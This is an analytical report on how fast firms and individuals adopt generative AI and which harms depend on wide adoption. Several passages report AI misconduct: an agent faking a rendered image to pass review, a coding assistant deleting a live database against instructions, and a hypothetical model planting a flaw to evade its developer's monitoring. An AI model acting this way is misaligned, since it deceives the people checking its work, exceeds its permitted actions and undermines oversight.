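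Adoption does seem to have slowed. Allen also finds a slowdown in the Census data, in the second quarter of 2025. But some of the evidence for a lasting plateau was weak. Daily use at work in the Real-Time Population Survey grew by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, so a comparison a few months later gives a very different impression. A difference between the two samples also seems a more likely explanation for the nine-point drop in Hartley's data than one in five users stopping within three months.

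Later data count against the plateau. Ramp's figure rose to 46.6% in December 2025 and by another ten percentage points by October 2026. The new Census series stayed flat through the winter, so in February it was still consistent with a plateau, but it then grew faster than the old series ever had. Because the Bureau had changed its question in November, nobody can tell whether or when the decline among large firms ended. The Economist's article had allowed for a recovery, noting that the spread of home computers slowed in the late 1980s and took off again in the 1990s.

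Kharazian reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October 2026, and he sees this as a warning for investors. It is much weaker evidence that use is slowing, because the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, fell by 21% in the same month. If spending on tokens rose by 1%, customers bought about 28% more of them (1.01/0.79 = 1.28). Part of the price fall may reflect a switch to cheaper models, which would make the extra tokens less valuable. Even so, an AI company's revenue can stall while its customers use its models more.

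### Health care and other industries

AI adoption seems to depend more on how much of the work people do at a desk than on how dangerous a mistake would be. In the Census data for September 21 to October 4, 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In finance and insurance, where mistakes are expensive and regulation is heavy, the rate was 33.9% in the spring. Retail was at about 14%, and hotels and restaurants were at about 8% at the end of 2025.

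The lead in health care is small and may be disappearing. Its twelve-week average fell from 2.9 points in the winter to 1.8 by early autumn, according to Kent Applied. In the two rounds after the Bureau changed its wording, the lead was less than half a point. A gap that small means little, since EIG, a think tank, puts the standard error for a single industry at one to three points. Adoption also varies widely within the sector, which includes child care as well as hospitals. Nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

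Among Ramp's customers, however, health care is behind both manufacturing and retail. One reason might be that hospitals often get AI as a feature of software they already buy, such as medical records systems, and Ramp's index doesn't count that. The retailers who use Ramp may also be unusually advanced.

These figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that high-stakes uses lag, because the claim is about tasks and the Census Bureau counts businesses. Across all industries, the most common use among adopters is sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%). A hospital can adopt AI early in those areas without using it for diagnosis. The figures do show that working in a dangerous field doesn't by itself keep an organisation from adopting AI.

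### How deeply firms use it

Most adopters use AI narrowly. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about. Since 18% of firms used AI, only about 8% of American firms used it in four or more functions at the start of 2026.

Some employees also use AI without a decision by their firm. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms, staff were using AI when the business was not. The real share is probably higher, because survey respondents can only report use they know about. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that official adoption misses part of what employees do.

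Executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% of them never used it. About nine in ten firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, but only 37% credited AI with any improvement in operating profit. Firms that have seen so little benefit are unlikely to have handed AI much of their important work, although a careless firm could create serious risks long before it made any money from AI.

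Business spending on AI is growing quickly from a modest base. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, including hardware and training, and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The typical firm spends far less than these averages suggest. Ramp's median customer paid $16.32 per employee per month in October 2026, or less than $200 a year. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was about $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times as much.

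That top 1% accounts for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses in Ramp's data. It is made up mostly of venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The average firm's adoption is therefore a poor guide to how extensively the heaviest users have adopted AI.

New uses can also grow quickly once firms have an AI supplier. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but the share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. The share of firms paying for AI rose by only a few percentage points over the same months, so a survey that counts adopters would not have shown most of that change.

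## How fast are individuals adopting AI, and is it faster than earlier technologies?

About 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the spring of 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. The personal computer and the internet both took longer to reach that share of adults. The AI Futures Project thinks AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever". Narayanan and Kapoor, in their AI as Normal Technology guide, reject the claim that people are adopting AI at unprecedented speed. Good data support both views, because many people now use AI but most of them use it for only a small part of what they do.

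### More than a billion users

ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold in about two years, then by half in the following year. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). It reached 900 million in late February 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced passing one billion active users on July 31. Two months later, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Russian news report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

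The early figures are for ChatGPT alone, while the July figure covers all of OpenAI's products, including its programming agent, Codex. News reports attribute the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT, but it may also include the other products. The difference is probably small, because OpenAI's two main work products have only about 35 million weekly users combined, and many of them presumably also use ChatGPT.

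Comparing companies is harder because they count users differently. Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users by the end of summer 2026, but OpenAI counts weekly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, warns against comparing the two for this reason. It also mentions that Meta's assistant had more than a billion monthly users by autumn 2025, about two years after its launch. Meta had put the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used. A user count can therefore reflect how a company distributes a product more than how much people want it.

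The Korea Times notes that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while OpenAI took less than four. The six years are counted from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Counting from its 2004 launch at Harvard, Facebook took more than eight. OpenAI was faster either way, though it could reach people through smartphones, which hardly anyone owned in 2006.

An older comparison, a widely shared chart, is much weaker evidence. It showed that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a social network isn't much use until your friends join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. They also argue that the chart captured curious people trying a famous new app, and that growth slowed sharply after that. ChatGPT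 had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later.

Later figures show that the slowdown didn't last. But later growth in users doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, which was that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

### How much people use it

Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week and someone who works with it all day both count as weekly users. Surveys of workers can distinguish occasional users from daily ones. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to the polling company Gallup (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

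Daily use is growing faster than occasional use, though. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that in Gallup's February survey, 50% of employees used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Daily use has since risen to 16%, an increase of almost a quarter, while use of any kind has risen to 53%, an increase of only 6%. An earlier Gallup survey cited by Allen put daily use at 8% in mid-2025, so daily use doubled in little more than a year.

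The most detailed figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask workers how many days they used generative AI in the previous week and roughly how long they used it each day, then compare the total with the hours they worked. People who answer online surveys might be unusually keen on technology. To check for this, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In the Pew survey, 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the online survey about half a year later, so any bias was probably small.

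In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

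Comin and Mestieri split total use into the number of users and the use per user, and the same method works here. If users and non-users work similar hours, the average weekly user had help from AI for 14.5% of their working time in 2024 (4.1/28.2) and 16.1% in 2026 (6.3/39.2). In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from 5.8 hours to 6.4. The number of users rose by 39% and the time per user by only 11%, so most of the growth in total use came from new users. People who already used AI in 2024 may have increased their use by more than 11%, since new users probably use it less and lower the average.

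People also use AI for only some of their tasks. In the same survey, Bick and his colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. Their Equitable Growth summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. Even among computer and information research scientists, 87% of whom used AI, different people used it for different parts of the job.

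Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use are in sensitive work. Based on the tasks involved, researchers had predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Workers also used it less than predicted for prescribing medical treatments and for checking that documents are accurate and follow the rules. The three economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that high-stakes uses lag, and these gaps are better evidence for that than a count of hospitals that have adopted AI for any purpose.

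The finding that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a thinking model on a given day dates from 2025, before GPT-5 began selecting automatically. The number of people using AI agents is now a more useful measure. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported 2 million weekly users for Codex, about 0.2% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT. By late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, which can operate other applications, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report. That was still about 3% of OpenAI's users. Part of the increase comes from including a second product, but a seventeenfold rise within months suggests that advanced uses can spread much faster than the overall number of users.

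### The comparison with the PC and the internet

The claim that generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies rests mostly on one finding from 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed, 2024) reported that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, 20% used PCs three years after the first mass-market model, and about 20% used the internet after two years. The comparison is unusually careful because the survey's questions were modelled on those the Census Bureau had asked about computers from 1984 onwards.

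The table extends the comparison to 2026. It counts use of any kind, at work or elsewhere.

| Technology and starting point | Time to about 20% | Time to about 40% | Time to about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC (IBM PC, August 1981) | 3 years | 12 years | less than 20 years |
| Internet (opened to commercial traffic, April 1995) | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Generative AI (ChatGPT, November 2022) | before the survey began | less than 2 years | 3.5 years |

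The latest adoption figure, 61.8% in spring 2026, is from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly data series. The series now gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, about five points above the 40% first published, so comparing the original figure with the latest one overstates the growth in between.

On the revised figures, adoption grew by 17 points in 1.75 years, or just under 10 points a year. The internet went from about 40% to about 60% in two years, or about 10 points a year. Generative AI reached 40% much sooner than the internet did, but since then it has spread at about the same rate. The PC spread far more slowly, taking about nine years to go from 20% to 40%.

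Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores price. A home PC was expensive, and most families also needed a modem and a paid subscription to get online. ChatGPT has a free version that works on devices people already own. Bick and his colleagues agree that cost probably explains much of AI's early lead, which came entirely from use outside work. In 2024, 34% of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. The survey questions also differed slightly, because the 1984 question asked only about use at home, while the 2024 figure includes use anywhere outside work.

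How much the objection matters depends on what the comparison is for. Paying a lot for a computer is much better evidence that a family expected to use it than opening a free account, which shows almost nothing. About 50 million of OpenAI's 900 million users were subscribers early in 2026, so roughly 95% paid nothing. But price is irrelevant to some harms, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can hurt someone with a free account as easily as a subscriber. The AI Futures Project similarly predicts that hours of use will rise quickly, and that the rise will be real even if it happens only because AI is extremely cheap.

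Early adoption at work was about as fast for generative AI as for personal computers, which employers generally paid for. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used computers at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's. Workers who were young, well paid or had degrees were more likely to use either technology. One difference was that more women than men used computers at work in 1984, because secretaries were among the first to get them.

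Generative AI has since overtaken the PC's pace of adoption at work too. By the end of 2025, when ChatGPT was three years old, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. That is 16 percentage points higher than the share for the PC at the same age. The share using generative AI rose to 45.2% in the spring of 2026. Hartley and his colleagues find a fall in use at work, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, but Gallup's larger surveys also show a rise.

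The second objection, about hours of use, is harder to settle because the 1984 survey asked only whether people used a computer directly, not what share of their working time they spent on one. A secretary with a word processor may well have used it for most of the day. If many early users were like that, PCs could have accounted for a larger share of work hours in 1984 than AI does now, despite having fewer users. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It's fair to say that a service can be important without taking up much time, but this doesn't show whether people are coming to depend on AI faster than they did on computers.

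The result also depends on the starting year chosen for each technology. Bick and his colleagues acknowledge that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make PC adoption look four years slower. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product, and they published its answers.

Counting from ChatGPT's release makes AI adoption look somewhat faster than it was, because ChatGPT was a sudden hit built on technology that was already available. OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. Counted from then, generative AI took about four years to reach 40% of American adults and six to reach 60%, only a year less than the internet in each case. That date is probably too early, since few members of the public could use GPT-3 at first,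 and the internet also had users before its 1995 start date. AI spread faster than the PC under any reasonable choice of dates, but its lead over the internet could be fairly small.

### Outside the United States

Most people who use AI live outside the United States. The country has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used OpenAI's products, more than 850 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would live elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the count also leaves out most of the people there who use Chinese chatbots.

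Americans are nevertheless much more likely than most people to use AI. In late 2024, about 19% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT in the past week, according to Bick and his colleagues, while OpenAI reported just over 300 million weekly users worldwide. About five billion people are in that age group, so at most about 6% of them used it weekly, unless OpenAI's count was too low. Americans were therefore about three times as likely to use ChatGPT as the world average. The gap has probably narrowed, because OpenAI's total has quadrupled since then, growing much faster than American adoption.

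Surveys of business leaders show the same ranking. Among executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026, those in the United States reported the highest adoption and those in Mexico and South Africa the lowest, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The executives expected the gaps to shrink over the next few years. Answers from executives at large companies may be a poor guide to what ordinary people do, especially in poorer countries, where most people don't work for such companies.

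These differences limit what American surveys can show about harms that depend on how many people use AI. For example, if a chatbot tends to reinforce delusions, most of the people it affects will probably be outside the United States, which has the best data on how people use chatbots.

### Which measures show unprecedented speed?

The speed of AI adoption is most clearly unprecedented in the number of people reached. No earlier general-purpose technology had a billion regular users within four years, and the share of American adults using generative AI is much larger than the share using the PC or the internet the same number of years after their introduction. Growth since 2024 has been fast, but the internet provides a precedent for it. The share of work that people do with AI is low, and there is no good historical figure to compare it with.

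The share of adults who use generative AI could also stay well above the share of work hours spent using it for several years. Under the logistic formula, the rise from 44.6% to 61.8% of adults gives a k of about 0.4 per year. At that rate, 80% of American adults would use generative AI by the second half of 2028. If the share of work hours keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach 25% in about 2031. A harm that requires most people to have tried AI could therefore arrive within a couple of years, while one that requires people to do much of their work with it might take until the 2030s.

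The estimate for work hours could badly understate reliance on AI if people switch to agents. The survey measures how long people spend using AI, which made sense when they had to type each question and read each answer. But an agent can work for hours after two minutes of instructions. Someone who hands a whole day's work to an agent might report less time using AI than someone who spends half an hour polishing an email with a chatbot.

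## Is adoption slow because of the users or because of the technology?

Firms may be slow to adopt AI partly because it can still be too unreliable to trust. The rest of the delay comes from the users, who have to approve a system, pay for it and change how they work. Better AI will shorten the delay caused by unreliability, but it may not shorten the rest.

Suppose a tool takes three years to become dependable and firms then take two years to adopt it, for a diffusion lag of five years. If AI progress were twice as fast, the tool would be dependable after a year and a half, and the lag would fall to three and a half years. If unreliability caused the whole five years, the same speedup would halve the lag, and a big enough jump in capability could remove it altogether. Slow adoption would then put no independent limit on harm. But if procurement, law and habit caused the whole five years,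 the lag could persist however much the models improved.

### Patel and Amodei's disagreement

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks people blame slow adoption for what are really failures of the technology. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse for what a model can't do.

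Patel compares AI with a new employee. An AI can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. An employer never quite knows how good a job applicant is, but it can vet a model once and then use as many copies as it likes. Yet firms still pay people more than $50 trillion in wages. Patel reasons that if AI could do the same work, firms would find it easier to take on than a person, so slow diffusion can't explain much of why they still rely on people.

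Amodei replied that slow adoption is real and doesn't come only from the models' limits. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A single developer can start using it almost at once, but a large firm has to get legal approval, check its security and set up everyone's access. Executives who don't work closely with AI have to decide that it is worth spending, say, $50 million on, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. By his account, start-ups and keen individual developers take up a new product many months before a large food company does.

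The firm has more work to do after the purchase. It may have to change its security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei grants that the model could do the rewriting, but says someone still has to tell it to.

Patel's comparison leaves out how much practice firms have at hiring people. They already have employment contracts, references, insurance and a fairly clear idea of who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. For an AI agent, they have to work out much of this from scratch. A faulty model could also make the same mistake for all 3,000 developers, whereas a bad hire does only one job badly.

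Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks that involve only text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' work at about seven out of ten and can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. As a podcaster, he presumably doesn't need a legal department's approval to use a tool, so Amodei's list of steps doesn't account for this case.

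Amodei also conceded that unreliability was blocking some uses. He said firms could not deploy models for many jobs until the models got better at operating a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, lists 89.3% on part of a later version of the test. If Amodei was right about the obstacle, it should now be much smaller.

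He describes two fast exponentials, one in model capability and a later one in AI's spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. But one company's revenue is a poor measure of diffusion, especially since a small group of heavy users accounts for most business spending on AI.

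Amodei also has a commercial interest in attributing slow adoption to customers' paperwork, since that implies the product is already good enough, and a forecast of rapid growth pleases investors. Anthropic talks to large buyers every day, so his description of their procedures is probably accurate, but he is less well placed to judge how much of their caution is justified.

### Can AI agents do the work unsupervised?

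*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, which makes it possible to study the technology separately from obstacles to adoption such as legal approval and users' habits. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

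An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In one typical failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered one that lasted eight seconds. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliveries, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliveries had several of these faults.

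A client who had relied on such an agent would have rejected 39 out of every 40 deliveries. That rejection rate is enough to explain why firms didn't hand over whole projects in 2025, without any theory about habit or procurement.

The technology then improved quickly. The best score was about 16% by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series. Over roughly the same thirteen months, the share of American businesses using AI rose only from about 17% to 25%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since a firm that uses a chatbot for advertisements counts as a user, but ability at this kind of work seems to have grown much faster than adoption.

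Even a score of 41.3% means that clients would reject almost three in five deliveries, and finding the bad ones takes skill. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to show a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, but it faked the picture with an image generator. A judge could catch this only by opening the model in the right software. As long as AI can't do such checks well, firms have to pay people to do them, which makes the agent that does the work less attractive, however cheap it is.

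The index also excludes projects that require teamwork or talking with the client, so it probably overstates how much of a real job an agent could take over.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that firms are also cautious because agents succeed unpredictably. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One required web research and work with files, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

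Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time and still differ in how useful they are to a buyer. One might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. The paper scores consistency on each task as (2p - 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success, and averages over tasks. The first agent scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep people on the others, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

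People can tolerate an unreliable AI system when someone checks its output, which helps to explain why coding assistants spread before unsupervised agents. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion, but an AI agent that handles an airline's refunds may send a customer the wrong one before anyone checks. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten might be a good assistant but unfit to work alone.

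One objection is that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. The formula partly supports this, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 and one with a 99% chance scores 0.96. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the objection holds only near perfect accuracy, which agents haven't reached on realistic tasks. The study used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and its newest models predate Claude Fable 5.2. Its results still suggest that unreliability slows adoption, and that this effect weakens more slowly than headline test scores imply.

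### Programmers write far more code but release little more software

Software is the best place to look for delays on the users' side, because programmers already use AI heavily and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users).

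Consumers didn't use more software either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines work from the previous stage with human effort. More code is of limited use if nobody has more time to review it. Suppose the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor A while human effort there stays the same. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, output from that stage grows by a factor of:

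(0.75 × A^(-3) + 0.25)^(-1/3)

Doubling the incoming work raises output by about 43%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by about 59%, and even an unlimited supply of code would barely raise output further. This limit holds only while people get no more help with the next stage. AI agents now prepare whole pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to check). The three economists expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the finished product.

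Human review could count as a limit of either the technology or its users. Firms review AI-written code partly because it contains mistakes, which better models can reduce, and partly because someone has to decide what is worth releasing and take responsibility for it. The flat use of new apps is more clearly a limit on the users' side, since better code doesn't give people more time to use their phones.

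*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where most of Amodei's obstacles were absent. Management wanted AI, paid for the tools and set no limits on their use. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and they reached the target in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. So even at an unusually favourable firm, it took most of a year after approval to get the full benefit.

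The two studies disagree about why the gains grew, and both explanations are probably partly right. Demirer et al. credit better models more than learning by users, because the gains follow the dates of major model launches. He et al. credit accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effects of three generations of models. After controlling for company-wide changes in each month, which would include a new model, they still found that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. This is good evidence that practice matters, though developers chose how much to use AI, and the heaviest users may have differed in other ways.

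The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest. The models might work less well on old code, or the company might need to reorganise that code before the models can help.

The extra code doubled the load on each of the company's reviewers. Automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so there was no obvious damage. But a human check that slows AI down can weaken because people are busy, even if the AI has become no more trustworthy.

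### Capability overhang

A *capability overhang* is the set of abilities that AI has but people aren't yet using. If Claude Fable 5.2 can do 41% of a set of freelance projects and clients still give nearly all such work to people, only part of the difference is overhang, because clients can't tell in advance which projects the model will get right.

Even the people who test the models miss some of the overhang. When the Center for AI Safety raised the best score from about 4% to 15.8%, it used newer models but also gave them a better setup. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it improved. The Center found this critic especially useful. Because the models and the setup changed together, the effect of each can't be separated, but a firm that just typed the brief into a chatbot would have got much less from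 the same model.

An overhang could shrink gradually, as one firm after another learns what the models can do and reorganises around them. People would then see the effects of wide use build up over years. The overhang could also shrink suddenly if AI agents took over installing AI. An agent might connect a new system to a firm's records, rewrite the old software that blocks it and write instructions for the staff. Better models would then speed up their own adoption, so the growth rate k in the logistic formula would rise with capability. Many firms might come to depend on similar systems before anyone had much experience of how they fail.

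A hypothetical firm might need eight months of technical work, then four months of legal review and budget approval, to adopt an agent. If AI cut the technical work to a week, the firm would finish in a little over four months instead of twelve. Even if AI eliminated the technical work, adoption would be only three times as fast as before, unless AI also shortened the approvals. It might help there by preparing documents, but it wouldn't make a quarterly board meet more often.

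The firm would also have to trust the agent with its most sensitive systems. Letting an agent change security permissions takes much more trust than letting a chatbot draft an email. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A few more cases like this could keep people in charge of installation for years, so a sudden catch-up depends on agents becoming more reliable, which has been happening slowly.

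The technology explanation looks most plausible at firms that have already approved an AI supplier. Among Ramp's customers, for example, AI spending on customer service grew much faster in 2026 than the number of firms paying for AI. These firms had already done much of the legal and procurement work.

### How to tell the causes apart

The most informative observation would be what existing customers do when a better model arrives. They have already signed a contract, and many can switch models without a new one. If unreliability was holding them back, they should give AI harder work within weeks. If habit or the need to reorganise was holding them back, their use should keep growing at its earlier pace.

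| What to observe | If the technology is the obstacle | If the users are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers after a better model arrives | Use jumps within weeks | Use keeps its earlier pace |
| Use of a model that has stopped improving | Soon levels off | Keeps growing for years |
| Small and large firms with the same task | Neither hands it over | Small firms hand it over first |

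The evidence on existing customers is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Cursor, a coding tool, in which developers sent its agent 44% more messages per week after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in late 2025. The increase was largest for complex tasks, as one would expect if the earlier models hadn't been good enough for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written also rose fastest after one of those releases. But the company was introducing its own tools at about the same time, so the new model may not have been the cause.

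American firms with 250 or more employees are much more likely to use AI than those with fewer than 50, although small firms should be ahead if approval procedures were the main obstacle everywhere. This comparison is hard to interpret because small firms may also have less to gain from AI or nobody with time to experiment. A fair test would have to compare how firms of different sizes handle the same task, such as answering routine customer emails. AI companies could probably make this comparison using their own records of when each customer switched models and how its use changed afterwards.

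## Which harms need many users, and which need few or none?

Slow adoption, whatever its cause, can delay a harm only if the harm needs many users. The number needed depends on how often users cause harm, how much damage each case does and how much of that damage defences absorb.

### A simple model of harm

Suppose N people or firms use an AI system. In a given year, a share h of them cause harm with it, by accident or on purpose, and each case would do damage D. Defences such as human checks and backups absorb a share a of that damage. The year's harm is then:

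H = N × h × D × (1 - a)

Suppose a million firms could use the contract-review tool. Each year, 2% of users sign a bad contract because the tool missed a clause. Each bad contract costs $50,000 on average, and lawyers undo half the damage. If every firm used the tool, the harm would be 1,000,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.5, or $500 million a year.

The *threshold share* is the share of possible users who must adopt AI before a given harm becomes large. Someone has to decide what counts as large. If the mark is $250 million a year, the threshold share for bad contracts is 50%. More generally, with M possible users and a mark of L:

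threshold share = L / (M × h × D × (1 - a))

A result above 1 means that the harm stays below the mark even if everyone adopts.

Better models can raise or lower the threshold share. A tool that missed fewer clauses would lower h and raise the threshold share. But firms might then trust it with contracts ten times as valuable. If h stayed the same, D would be ten times as large and the threshold share would fall from 50% to 5%. A gain in capability can therefore make even a harm that needs many users arrive sooner.

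The formula assumes that every user adds the same amount of harm. That is wrong when users' systems affect each other, as automated trading systems did in the Flash Crash. If harm grew with the square of the share of firms using AI, it would total $125 million of the possible $500 million when half of firms had adopted, and would not reach $250 million until 71% had. Such harm would arrive later than the formula predicts, then grow more abruptly.

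### Three classes of harm

Bad contracts are an example of a *harm that grows with use*. No single case matters much to society, and it takes 10,000 of them to reach the $250 million mark, so slow adoption limits this kind of harm.

Suppose that a criminal group uses an AI model to break into a company that runs the payroll for thousands of firms. The attack would do $500 million of damage, but defences prevent half of it. One such attack is still enough to reach the mark, so this is a *few-user harm*. The formula is a poor guide to when it will happen, because it treats the people who cause harm as a fixed share of all users. If one user in 100,000 were a capable criminal, and criminals adopted AI no sooner than anyone else, the first might appear after about 100,000 people had adopted it. But criminals who expect to make money from a new model have a strong reason to be among its first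 users.

A single user who isn't a criminal could also cause widespread harm, such as an official who lets a chatbot set a country's tariffs. Some reporters suspected in 2025 that this had happened. Fraud is a less clear case because each swindler can cheat only so many people, so a large total may take thousands of swindlers. They would still be a tiny share of AI users.

Slow adoption can make harms that need few users worse. If firms need AI to find the holes in their software before attackers do, slow adoption may leave more of those holes unfixed while the attackers improve.

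A *harm that begins inside the developer* needs no outside users at all. Suppose a company has an unreleased model write part of the code for its next one, and the model inserts a flaw that later lets it evade the company's monitoring. The company has no customers for either model, so N is zero and the formula gives no harm, which is plainly wrong. The total needs a second term for damage that starts within the company:

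H = N × h × D × (1 - a) + damage that begins inside the developer

Harms that need a few users are worth separating from harms that need none, even though the developer's staff could be counted as a few users. A developer can prevent many few-user harms by not releasing a model, provided nobody steals it, but this doesn't prevent harms that begin with the company's own use of the model.

### How long would each class wait?

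According to Census figures that Kent Applied compiled, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. This implies a logistic growth rate k of about 0.5 a year. Because k varied between about 0.3 and 0.7 within that period, the table gives dates for rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

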